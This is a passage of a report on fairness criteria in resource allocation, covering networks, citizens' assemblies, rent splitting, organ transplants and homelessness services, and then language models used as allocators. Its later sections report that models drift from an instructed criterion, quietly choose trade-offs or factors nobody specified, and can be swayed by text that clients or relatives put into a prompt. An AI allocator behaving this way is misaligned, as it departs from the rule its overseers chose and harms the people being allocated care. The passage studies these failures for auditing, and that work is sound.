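| Criterion | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Product | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Leximin | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The sum criterion shuts out the long connection because that connection uses twice as much capacity for the same speed. The product criterion, which the mathematician Frank Kelly introduced to networks in 1997 as proportional fairness, slows the long connection down without shutting it out. Kelly and his colleagues showed that a network can reach this result without a central optimiser. Each cable signals how congested it is, and each sender adjusts its speed in response.

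Hall and colleagues list proportional fairness on the Internet and fair scheduling in mobile base stations among the successes engineers have implemented at scale. The Internet's standard method only approximates the product criterion, because it gives less speed to connections whose signals take longer to travel. A base station can follow the criterion more closely by serving, at each moment, the phone with the highest ratio of currently available speed to average speed so far. A phone that could get 2 megabits per second and has averaged 1 goes ahead of one that could get 10 and has averaged 8.

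Cloud companies use max-min fairness on the private networks between their data centres. The repeated rounds that leximin usually needs became a bottleneck on large networks. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the rounds with a single optimisation, and some of its methods allow limited unfairness in return for speed. Microsoft deployed the work on the network behind its Azure cloud service, where it made the computation about three times faster with no loss of quality.

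Engineers have disputed whether these systems compare the right things. Bob Briscoe argued in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007) that equal speeds for connections are a poor measure of fairness between people, because one person can open many connections and use them all day. Someone with ten connections on a crowded cable can get ten times as much capacity as a neighbour with one. The measure also leaves out what people use their connections for, although a slow connection harms a video call more than an overnight backup.

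### Chances of selection

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. The organisers invite many people, and those willing to serve form a pool. The panel has to match the population on features such as age, gender and education, but some groups volunteer much more often than others, so the organisers cannot give everyone in the pool the same chance of being selected.

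Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, made volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Their best-known method applies leximin to those chances and finds a lottery over complete panels that all meet the quotas.

In an invented example, the lottery is for a panel of two that must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person who is worried about climate change and one who is not. The organisers can therefore pair a worried graduate with an unworried non-graduate, or a worried non-graduate with an unworried graduate.

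| Volunteers | Number | Chance if a coin decides the kind of pair | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried graduates | 6 | 8.3% | 10% |
| Worried non-graduates | 4 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Unworried graduates | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Unworried non-graduates | 1 | 50% | 60% |

Leximin uses the first kind of pair 60% of the time, which raises the lowest chance from 8.3% to 10%. This does not reduce the total, because the chances always add up to the number of seats. The sum criterion therefore ranks every lottery equally, and the usual conflict between raising the total and helping the worst off does not arise.

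By the time the paper appeared, organisers had used the method to select more than 40 assemblies. In data from ten assemblies, it gave people substantially fairer chances of selection than the best earlier method. But it equalises chances only among people who replied to the invitation.

Leximin also gives volunteers a reason to lie. If one of the six worried graduates claimed to be unworried, her chance would rise from 10% to 22%. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* that leximin is highly vulnerable to this kind of misreporting, and proposed other objectives under which the possible gain shrinks as the pool grows.

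*Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) uses leximin to assign unused classrooms to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. California requires school districts to share space fairly with these schools, and the researchers worked with a large district on the problem. A school counted as satisfied only if it got all the rooms it needed at a site it found acceptable. The researchers applied leximin to each school's chance of being satisfied.

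The researchers proved that, under this yes-or-no measure, no school would prefer another's chances and no group of schools could gain by lying. Unlike seats on a panel, classrooms can stay empty, so leximin could reduce the total number filled. They proved a limit on this loss, and the method performed very well on several measures of efficiency in tests on real data. The yes-or-no measure is crude, though, because it treats a site next door and a barely acceptable one across town as equally good, and counts a school with 800 pupils the same as one with 100.

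### Rent and household goods

Spliddit, a free website that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2014, let people divide things using methods from fair division theory. To split the rent, each flatmate said how much each room was worth, and each flatmate's values had to add up to the total rent.

Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting a rent of 1,000 dollars for two rooms. Ann values the rooms at 700 and 300 dollars, and Ben values them at 600 and 400. If Ann takes the first room and pays between 600 and 700 dollars, neither would prefer the other's room at the other's rent. At 600 dollars, Ann gets a room worth 100 more than she pays and Ben gains nothing. At 700, the gains are reversed. Spliddit would have set Ann's rent at 650 dollars, leaving each of them 50 dollars ahead, because it applied maximin, choosing the division with the largest minimum gain from those that left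 nobody envious.

Spliddit adopted the maximin method for dividing rent in April 2015. Gal, Mash and colleagues asked Spliddit users about their own flats in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (2016), and the users found the maximin division significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free division. The method assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is doubtful if one flatmate is much poorer than the others.

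For goods such as inherited furniture, each person distributed 1,000 points among the items. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2016) recounts a user's complaint about the site's first method. The user had tested it with three people who each gave 200 points to each of five items. One person got three items and the others got one each, although the site could have given two people two items each and the third person one.

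The sum criterion and maximin both rate these divisions equally, since the total is 1,000 points and the lowest level is 200 in each. The product criterion scores the uneven division at 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million, and the better one at 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million. Spliddit switched to the product criterion. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, as long as everyone can get something they value, the resulting division also passes the one-item envy test that Boehmer and Kreisel study.

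### Livers in the United Kingdom

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the NHS considered allocating livers by need, by survival after a transplant, or by the extra life gained from one. These options correspond to the three practices Das distinguishes.

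Since March 2018, the NHS has used a computer to rank adult patients across the country for each liver from a donor who died of a brain injury, based on the extra life each patient is predicted to gain. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected results as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the scheme as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to offer organs based on statistically predicted benefit.

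The program ranks patients by their Transplant Benefit Score. It predicts how many days each patient would live over the next five years without a transplant, and how many with the liver on offer. The score is the difference. A day of life counts equally for everyone, so patients can be compared.

Giving each liver to the patient with the highest score applies the sum criterion to one liver at a time. This does not always produce the largest total over time, and Das makes the same point about rules based on predicted improvement. Suppose X would gain 1,000 days from today's liver or 950 from another next month, while Y would gain 900 from today's liver but would die before next month without it. The scheme gives today's liver to X, for a gain of 1,000 days. Giving it to Y and the next one to X would gain 1,850 days.

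### Why younger patients scored lower

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) modelled the score using data on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The typical older and younger patients were equally ill on the standard British scale of liver disease, but their scores differed greatly.

| Median for each age group | 25 to 49 | 60 and over |
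|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction that younger patients can survive longer without a transplant. The predictions for life after a transplant are nearly the same because the program stops counting at five years (1,826 days). If it counted whole lives, and the younger patient would live 30 years after a transplant and the older one 12, their gains over going without one would be about 27.6 and 11.3 years. The younger patient would then come first.

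The five-year limit therefore matters a great deal. The designers chose it because they lacked longer-term data when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a statement by seven patient groups. The groups asked for more weight on years beyond the fifth and for peer review of the calculation, whose weights they found unclear. Attia and colleagues warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions of survival without a transplant inaccurate.

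The score also leaves out patients' quality of life. Primary sclerosing cholangitis, or PSC, damages the bile ducts and often appears in people's twenties or thirties. In the groups' statement, one patient describes waiting more than three years, unable to work or do much beyond napping on the sofa. Another had an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. A program that counts only survival gives these patients no extra priority for such symptoms, even though a transplant could end them. The groups accept that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is hard.

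### What the scheme changed

*Transplant benefit-based offering* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the yearly groups since. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. Because national sharing started at the same time as the score, and the pandemic followed two years later, these figures cannot isolate the effect of the criterion.

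The score also determines only a minority of allocations. Up to September 2025, about 2,600 of the 6,623 livers transplanted under the scheme's rules or alongside them went to a patient on the main waiting list whom the computer had named. Other livers went to children and emergencies, or to patients a hospital chose after others had declined the offer. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped never entered the national ranking, and local doctors decided who got them. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls this discretion a lifeline for some PSC patients, because doctors could use it to help people the score had disadvantaged.

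The designers had already made one exception to the criterion, because for some patients the risk of dying is a poor measure of how badly they need a transplant. A random draw sends about a tenth of the livers on the ordinary national list to a separate queue, which the program ranks by waiting time.

NHS Blood and Transplant has since changed the calculation twice. It updated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. A full review followed. According to PSC Support's response to the draft in September 2025, the committee recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, a right of appeal and a tool for calculating scores. It also recommended no longer using unadjusted age in the score.

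Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead implementation. Rowe co-authored the study that found the difference between age groups. The organisation entered 2026 with a plan to replace the score but was still using the old one. PSC Support was worried about delay because some changes that officials had agreed to earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

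Changing the criterion from benefit to need will not by itself help younger patients. If need is measured by predicted survival without a transplant, the present model still puts older patients first, because it predicts 263 days for them and 861 for younger patients. If need is measured by the standard severity scale, the two groups are equal. The committee's recommendation about age may therefore matter more than the change of criterion.

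### Lungs in the United States

In March 2023, the US transplant network adopted a different kind of formula for lungs, called continuous distribution. Each patient can get a total of up to 100 points, based on several factors.

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood group, height or antibodies that make a match hard to find | 15 |
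| Short distance and easy transport | 10 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 |

The formula is not a pure welfare criterion, since it gives points for past donation even if that doesn't affect how much a patient would benefit. It adds up different considerations for one patient, whereas the sum criterion adds up welfare across patients. Anyone can see how much each consideration counts. For example, being a child is worth 20 points, or four fifths of the range for urgency.

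In Britain, patients over 60 score about twice as high as patients under 50 because of a statistical model and a five-year limit, not because anyone chose that difference. The American network did choose its weights, partly by asking patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the factors in pairs, so critics can dispute a weight directly. But chosen weights can also have unintended effects. In September 2023, six months after the system started, the network increased the points for blood group because patients with group O were getting fewer transplants than expected.

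The US system for allocating livers uses a standard severity score to put the sickest patients first. When the score understates a patient's need, the hospital can ask a national board for an exception that raises it. UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposed, for example, that patients with liver cancer who have had immunotherapy be eligible for an exception. Exceptions keep the basic formula simple, but they make some patients' places on the waiting list depend on how the board interprets its guidance.

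### The price of leximin in homelessness services

Economists and computer scientists measure a criterion's effect on total losses with the price of fairness, which divides the total under that criterion by the lowest total possible. In *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice*, Nguyen, Das and Garnett calculated it for 13,940 households that had asked for help with homelessness. Each household could get one of four services: help to stay in its home, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or transitional housing. The calculation used an estimate of each household's risk of needing homelessness services again after each service.

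They compared three ways of dividing the available places. The first minimised the expected number of households that would return. The second applied leximin to the households' risks of returning, a rule they treat as a version of "neediest first". The third applied leximin to the households' losses, where a household's loss is how much higher its risk is than it would be with the service that suits it best.

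| | Lowest total | Leximin on risks | Leximin on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected returns | 3,682 | 3,774 | 3,692 |
| Price of fairness | 1 | 1.025 | 1.003 |
| Highest risk of any household | 93.0% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Largest loss of any household | 8.0 points | 18.3 points | 7.5 points |

Leximin would therefore lower the highest risk by 3.3 percentage points but lead to 92 more returns, an increase of 2.5%. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a modest improvement for the worst off. The highest risk stays near 90% because some households are likely to return whichever service they get.

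Leximin can increase the number of returns when such households exist. Suppose there is one place in a good service and one in a weak service. Household X has a 90% risk of return with the good service and 93% with the weak one, while household Y has 10% and 60%. Leximin gives X the good place, so the expected number of returns is 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. Giving it to Y would lower this to 1.03. Leximin on losses gives Y the good place, because missing the good service raises X's risk by only 3 percentage points but would raise Y's by 50.

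In theory, the ratio of total risk under leximin to the lowest achievable total can be almost as high as the number of people. Nguyen and colleagues construct a case in which leximin raises everyone else's risk from zero to nearly 100% to lower one person's risk very slightly. The measured ratio was far below this limit, and it stayed low in most of their simulations. It was highest where most risks were either very low or very high.

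The 2.5% figure depends on which households are counted. If we count those that stay out of the system instead of those that return, leximin lowers the total from 10,258 to 10,166, or 0.9%. Both percentages also include households that no service would have affected. An authority deciding whether to use leximin should look at the 92 extra returns and at what the highest-risk households gain.

Leximin on losses also has a moral drawback. It gives little priority to people who will probably do badly whatever happens, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this can amount to giving up on them. Similarly, Das notes that many countries give organs to the sickest patients first even where this lowers the total benefit, partly because people do not want to live in a society that might abandon them.

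The measure is also open to dispute. Returning to the system is a bad outcome, but people may also stay away because they have died, moved away or given up on getting help. Each estimate is partly a guess about what would have happened with a service the household never received. Das notes that these guesses are least reliable for households of a kind that rarely got that service in the past. He also mentions reports that people in Los Angeles gave false answers on questionnaires to get a higher vulnerability score.

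### Which measures people accept

The criterion generally caused little trouble when systems applied it to data rates, chances of selection or equal budgets of points. In organ and housing allocation, critics challenged the measure it was applied to at least as often as the criterion itself.

The difference comes from how much each number leaves out. A shared unit is not enough to explain it, since the risk of returning to homelessness is a probability, just like the chance of a seat on an assembly, and a day of life is as definite a unit as a megabit. A volunteer for an assembly wants a seat, and her chance of getting one captures most of what the lottery can do for her. A patient with PSC wants to sleep, work and live for decades, but the score measures only whether he is alive during the next five years.

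The stakes may also explain part of the pattern. Briscoe's objection to comparing connections was as basic as the patient groups' objection to the liver score, but few Internet users have heard of it. Flatmates could ignore Spliddit's answer, whereas patients cannot switch to another liver scheme. None of these cases combines a life-or-death decision with a measure that everyone accepts, so they cannot show how much a better measure would reduce the conflict.

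Some disputes are about the criterion itself, such as whether helping the households at greatest risk justifies 92 extra returns to homelessness. Another was about the UK's rules for donated hearts, which placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Critics said children waited five times as long. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for these hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

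Home care is closer to the liver scheme than to the data network, so the authority would have to defend both C's questionnaire score and the criterion.

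## Instructing a language model to follow a criterion

Data networks, Spliddit and the UK's liver scheme all use formulas that programmers wrote. An authority could instead describe its criterion in a sentence, attach its clients' details and ask a language model who should get care. This would be easy to set up, and the model could read case notes that no points formula can use. But the approach would work only if the model applied the criterion.

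Suppose the home-care authority tells a model to make the lowest welfare level as high as possible. The right answer is Q, where A, B and C have 50, 40 and 30 points. The model could go wrong in three ways:

- It could misunderstand the criterion. For example, it might take the request as a call for equality and choose S, where everyone has 25.
- It could fail to compute the allocation. This is more likely if the authority supplies a list of needs and available hours instead of four finished allocations.
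- It could drift to another criterion. It might choose Q in the first few cases and then P in a similar one, because A's case notes are longer or more moving.

A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these happened, but the remedies are different. A clearer definition can correct a misunderstanding and a calculator can correct the arithmetic, but neither will stop a model from drifting from the criterion.

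### What happened when researchers named the criterion

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on ten small allocation problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. Each problem involves two or three people and three to six indivisible items, and some also include a little money. Hosseini and Khanna gave each model every problem 100 times.

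They first asked for the fairest allocation without naming a criterion. Across the ten problems, people made the outcome as equal as possible in 31% of their answers, and the models did so in 7% to 9%. In one problem, the most common human answer gave each of three people 45 points. GPT-4o gave this answer once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Llama's most common answer gave them 48, 20 and 97 points.

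The researchers then replaced the last line of the request with a definition of one criterion. They did this for several problems, including a new one in which each criterion leads to a different answer. In the new problem, two people value three items as follows, and the allocator may throw items away.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

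The largest total comes from giving each item to the person who values it more, which leaves the first person with 80 points and the second with 40. Maximin requires giving item 3 to the second person, who values it less, for a result of 45 and 65. For equality, the first person gets item 3, the second gets item 1, and the allocator throws item 2 away, so both have 35. (Throwing everything away would also make them equal, at zero.)

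The next table shows how many of each model's 100 attempts satisfied the criterion in the instruction.

| Criterion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| Maximin | 87 | 71 | 40 | 31 |
| Equality | 12 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

All four models satisfied maximin significantly more often when the researchers named it than when they simply asked for a fair allocation. But the success rate fell on larger problems. With three people and four items, Claude satisfied maximin 38 times, Gemini 26, GPT-4o 23 and Llama 5.

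The models often described handing out items one by one to people who valued them highly. This method suits the sum criterion but not maximin. A short program could solve the two-person problem by checking all 27 ways to allocate or discard the three items.

### Failing to compute, or following another rule

In another experiment, Hosseini and Khanna gave models a menu of four or five finished allocations and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o picked the equal one in more than 60% of attempts on each of five problems, and Claude picked it in more than 70% on four of the five. Both had rarely produced such allocations themselves, so difficulty in finding them probably explains much of the gap. However, Hosseini and Khanna did not instruct the models to follow the equality criterion here, so this experiment does not measure how well the models follow instructions.

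Gemini and Llama picked the equal allocation from the menu less than 2% of the time. On another menu, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o picked the smallest gap 89 times out of 100, while Gemini picked the largest 93 times. Choosing from a menu requires little calculation, so Gemini probably chose this way mainly because it treated something other than equality as fair.

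Misunderstanding also contributed, since some of the models' explanations misused the definition of a fairness notion or compared two numbers wrongly. The ambiguity of the word "maximin" cannot be the main reason, because the instruction spelled out the criterion in a full sentence.

Giving the model a character, such as an official who cares about the worst off, may not prevent drift. The researchers told each model that it cared about a particular fairness notion. They saw little difference overall between this and a direct instruction, and neither worked consistently. In the two-person problem, the character was clearly worse for maximin. Claude satisfied the criterion 59 times with the character and 87 times with the direct instruction, compared with 41 and 71 for GPT-4o, 15 and 40 for Gemini, and 6 and 31 for Llama.

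Showing the models a worked example before asking for the fairest allocation had mixed effects. In one problem with three people, Claude produced an allocation that satisfies both equality and maximin 44 times after seeing the example, and GPT-4o produced it 28 times. In another problem, the equal allocation does not satisfy maximin, and no model produced it more than three times.

Consistent answers to one version of a problem can also give the false impression that a model follows a stable rule. When the researchers required a fixed answer format in a problem with six items, Gemini chose the allocation that maximized both the total and the lowest level in 99 of 100 attempts. After they shuffled the items, it chose that allocation only 7 times.

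### Newer models

GPT-4o and the other three models date from 2024. Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and many can write and run a short program, so they would probably find these allocations much more often. Fixing the arithmetic would not guarantee that a model keeps to the criterion.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on a different task. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged its own share. In one question, the pirate values the whole treasure at 236 dollars and receives items worth 73 dollars. A quarter of the total is 59 dollars, so the share passes one common test of fairness, under which each of four people should get at least a quarter by their own valuation.

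The researchers gave the models the same sequences of questions that 150 people had answered. In the main comparison, the models' answers matched individual people's answers between 55% and 67% of the time. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. The models were generally stricter than people and more strongly favoured divisions in which nobody would prefer another person's share.

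A system told to follow maximin, for example, should disagree with people who favour something else, so agreement with people is not the right measure for an allocator with a fixed criterion. The more important finding for an authority is that the wording of the question affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models that could see everyone's shares. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked whether it was at least a quarter or whether another pirate had a better one, but when asked whether to keep the share or swap it, they tended to look for whatever gave them the most.

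So two officials who wanted the same thing could get different standards by phrasing their requests differently. Naming the criterion might prevent this, but the study did not test that. The models in the study also judged their own shares instead of dividing things between other people. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.6-Terra would follow maximin if an authority asked it to.

Training on human answers did not solve the problem either. When Han and colleagues trained two of the smaller models on people's judgements, the models matched those judgements more closely, mainly by giving the most common human answer more often. If an authority trained a model on its staff's past decisions, the model might likewise favour their most common decision, even when it conflicted with the criterion.

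### Allocating over a long series of cases

The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* tested 20 models on 63 streams of 50 tasks each. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned every task, such as a mathematics problem, to one of 12 workers, which were smaller language models. A worker earned a commission for trying a task, whether or not it succeeded.

The benchmark measures fairness as 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each worker received, so 1 means that all had the same number. It measures efficiency as successful tasks divided by the computing cost, and it multiplies fairness by efficiency to get a combined score. (The scores below differ slightly from the product of the two columns, presumably because of averaging.)

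| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2, the fairest model | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting), the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

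Choosing the worker with the fewest tasks was much fairer than any model. This rule and the efficiency rule both had higher combined scores than all 20 models, and random choice scored higher than 15 of them. Greater efficiency cannot always justify the models' lower fairness, since Grok 4 was both less fair and less efficient than the fewest-tasks rule.

The models were instructed to assign work "fairly and efficiently", which does not specify how to balance the two, much like a statute that mentions both need and efficiency. These results therefore do not show that the models disobeyed a criterion. The models struck the balance very differently, with fairness scores from 0.415 to 0.637. An authority that gave such an instruction would be choosing a trade-off when it chose a model, probably without knowing it.

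The models also kept only the three most recent turns of the conversation. This limited their ability to plan, but it can't fully explain the inequality, because the feedback after each task included every worker's running total and the current Gini index.

A more basic limitation is that the benchmark uses the number of tasks to measure welfare. This is reasonable if only the commission matters, but a person who needs the money and one who is already exhausted would not benefit equally from another task. A rule that equalises the number of tasks scores well partly because of this choice of measure.

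Some of the lost efficiency came from poor estimates of the workers' abilities. The models received each worker's initial test scores and later its results on the job. GPT-5's assignments followed the initial scores closely, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. A home-care model with the same tendency might keep relying on a client's first assessment after her condition had changed.

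The experiments with different prompts give some evidence of drift. When the researchers asked for shorter explanations, most models became less fair. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to about 0.45 when it could write only one sentence, although GPT-5's hardly changed. The length of an explanation doesn't affect what the workers deserve, so limiting it should not have changed the fairness of a model following a fixed criterion.

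The temptations and threats mentioned earlier each raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, but temptations lowered efficiency by about 7 points and threats by about 6. Appeals to evidence and shared values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Responding to incentives is not necessarily a mistake, because a threatened penalty for inequality is also evidence that equality matters. But if text in a prompt can shift the trade-off this much, the authority has to control who can add text to the prompt, including clients and relatives whose letters the model reads.

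### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis and in how many family members depended on them. Nine of the choices varied only one of these factors, and the other five varied at least two. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times, and the researchers compared the results with people's answers to the same questions.

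Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose those with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose as people did when patients differed only in their number of dependents, but not when they also differed in age or drinking.

These models had no instruction about whether dependents should matter. An authority using the sum criterion would count dependents only if its welfare measure included the patient's family. A model without that instruction still has to choose someone, so it may decide whether dependents count without anyone noticing.

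ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (September 2026) notes that the human participants had no specified medical training, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) contrasted the models with human doctors. The participants' answers are evidence of public opinion, not of how a transplant team would decide.

People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the eight models with published figures did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such uniform answers hide reasonable disagreement. This is a fair concern about a model that advises people on moral questions, but uniformity is partly an advantage in an allocator, since patients with the same details should get the same result. We should also expect less variation from repeated runs of a single model than from many people with different views.

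The models rarely chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered this as a third option, though people often did. This is a more serious problem for an allocator, because a model that nearly always chooses one patient will not follow an authority's rule to draw lots between equal claims. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them choose the coin more often, but their indecision still did not match people's. It would be simpler for the authority to have an ordinary program detect ties and draw lots.

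### Letting a solver make the allocation

The same division of labour can cover the whole allocation. The authority describes what it wants, a language model translates the description into an explicit objective, and ordinary optimisation software finds the allocation.

If the authority in the earlier problem of dividing 12 hours of care between A, B and C asks to make the worst-off client as well off as possible, the model should write the linear program for maximin given there, and the solver finds the allocation. For a problem of this kind, using a solver avoids the errors that come from handing out one hour or item at a time. It also prevents drift between cases, because the same objective applies until somebody changes it. Staff can read that objective before it affects anyone.

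The model can still turn the request into the wrong objective, which the solver will then carry out precisely. Suppose the authority asks for small differences between clients, and the model writes a program that only minimises the largest gap. The solver may return an answer that gives nobody any care, because all three clients then have zero points and there is no gap. Giving them one, two and three hours would put everyone at 6 points, but the program rates both answers equally.

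A language model allocating the hours directly would probably not leave everyone without care, since hardly anyone who writes about home care recommends that. A solver lacks this background knowledge. Using one avoids arithmetic errors but removes a safeguard, so the authority has to state requirements that a person would take for granted. Even the correct maximin program can leave half of the 12 hours unused, as noted earlier.

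The translation also doesn't make a vague request precise, but it shows how the model interpreted the request. If the authority asks for priority to the neediest and efficient use of resources, the model might write an objective that adds total welfare to twice the lowest welfare level. In the original example, P and Q would tie at that weight. Officials can then discuss whether two is the right weight, whereas a model that allocated the hours directly would apply some trade-off without stating it.

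In 2024, Verma and colleagues developed a related method, the Social Choice Language Model, for allocating limited help in settings such as public health. A health worker might ask a program to favour both older mothers and poorer ones, but an objective that serves one group well may take help away from the other. The language model proposes several objectives, and a separate component, the adjudicator, scores how well each one serves the different parts of the request. The adjudicator then selects an objective using the user's chosen welfare criterion.

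Suppose one objective scores 90 for helping older mothers and 20 for helping poorer ones, and another scores 50 for both. The adjudicator would select the first under the sum criterion and the second under maximin. Verma and colleagues found that their method selected more balanced objectives than methods that left the choice to the language model. But the adjudicator applies the criterion to the parts of a request instead of the welfare of individual people, so even under maximin the selected objective could leave a particular mother very badly off. An authority that wants to apply maximin across its clients therefore has to put it in the objective that the solver uses.

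A solver cannot correct a poor welfare measure either. The authority might also have a language model estimate each client's welfare from case notes for the solver to use. If A's notes were so vivid that the model put his welfare at a third of its true level under every allocation, maximin would pick R instead of Q. C would then get 20 points instead of 30, even though the objective was right and the solver worked correctly.

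Some translation errors are easy to catch. The authority can run the model's objective on P, Q, R and S, where it already knows that maximin should pick Q. If the objective picks S, it probably encodes equality instead of maximin, and the authority can correct it before any client loses care.

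## Checking that a deployed allocator follows its criterion

Somebody has to check that a running allocator follows the criterion the authority chose. Hall and colleagues point out that engineers have standards for certifying that a control system is stable, but still need a framework for certifying that it divides resources as society wants. An auditor for the home-care service would therefore have to devise her own procedure. She could start with the specification, test the program on invented cases, and then track what happens to clients.

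### Reading the specification

The specification should answer five questions:

- What number stands for welfare, and does it describe people before or after they receive care?
- Does the authority assume that it can compare people's levels of welfare, the sizes of their gains, both or neither?
- Which criterion ranks the allocations, and how does it break ties?
- What values do the parameters have, such as α, γ or any weights?
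- Who authorised each of these choices?

If the document leaves one of these out, the program still contains an answer, probably one a programmer chose. The answers also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if the questionnaire shows only who is worse off than whom, the authority has no basis for using the sum criterion, and the auditor can report this before she runs anything.

Part of the calculation that sets funding levels in Australia's home-care program is hard to find. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describes three layers: what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. According to an internal email from October 2025, the legal rules spell out the first two layers but not the equations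 for the third.

The same papers state the aim as equal funding for people with similar characteristics and needs. This requires only consistency, so a program that put everyone on the lowest of the eight funding levels would satisfy it. Like the rule of serving urgent cases first, the aim does not specify how much other people should give up to help the frailest.

### Testing the rule on invented cases

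Suppose the home-care specification names maximin. The auditor can start by giving the allocator P, Q, R and S with their original welfare numbers. If it chooses anything but Q, that suggests it is following one of the other three criteria. But several rules besides these four also lead to Q, so she needs more cases to tell them apart from maximin.

Maximin uses only the order of people's welfare levels, so its choice should stay the same if she squares everyone's numbers or takes their cube roots. The last column of the table adds a choice between two new allocations and lists the welfare of A, B and C in that order.

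| Rule in the program | Original numbers | Squares | Cube roots | 90, 30, 30 or 29, 31, 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Q | Q | Q | 90, 30, 30 |
| Half the average plus half the lowest | Q | P | Q | 90, 30, 30 |
| Alpha-fair with α = 2 | Q | Q | R | 90, 30, 30 |
| Smallest gap, after removing options that are worse for everyone | Q | Q | Q | 29, 31, 31 |

Each of the three wrong rules fails only one test. An alpha-fair rule with α = 3 would pass all the tests, but adding a choice between giving three people 31 points each and giving them 90, 90 and 30 would detect it. Maximin picks the equal split, while an alpha-fair rule does so only if α is above about 34.5.

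Other tests come from the conditions that a criterion should meet.

| Test | Correct result under maximin | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A's and C's numbers | Still Q, with A now at 30 | A hidden weight on a person, or on something linked to them such as a postcode |
| Delete S | Still Q | The program rescales welfare using the range of available options |
| Offer only Q and S | Q | The program minimises inequality |
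| List Q twice, once with longer case notes | A tie between the two versions | The program responds to something other than welfare |

If the law gives some clients priority, swapping the numbers may properly change the choice, but only as far as the stated weights imply. In the test with Q and S, S needs to be more equal as well as worse for everyone. If the auditor instead offered an option that gave each client five points less than Q does, a program that minimised gaps would rate the two options equally and might pass by chance.

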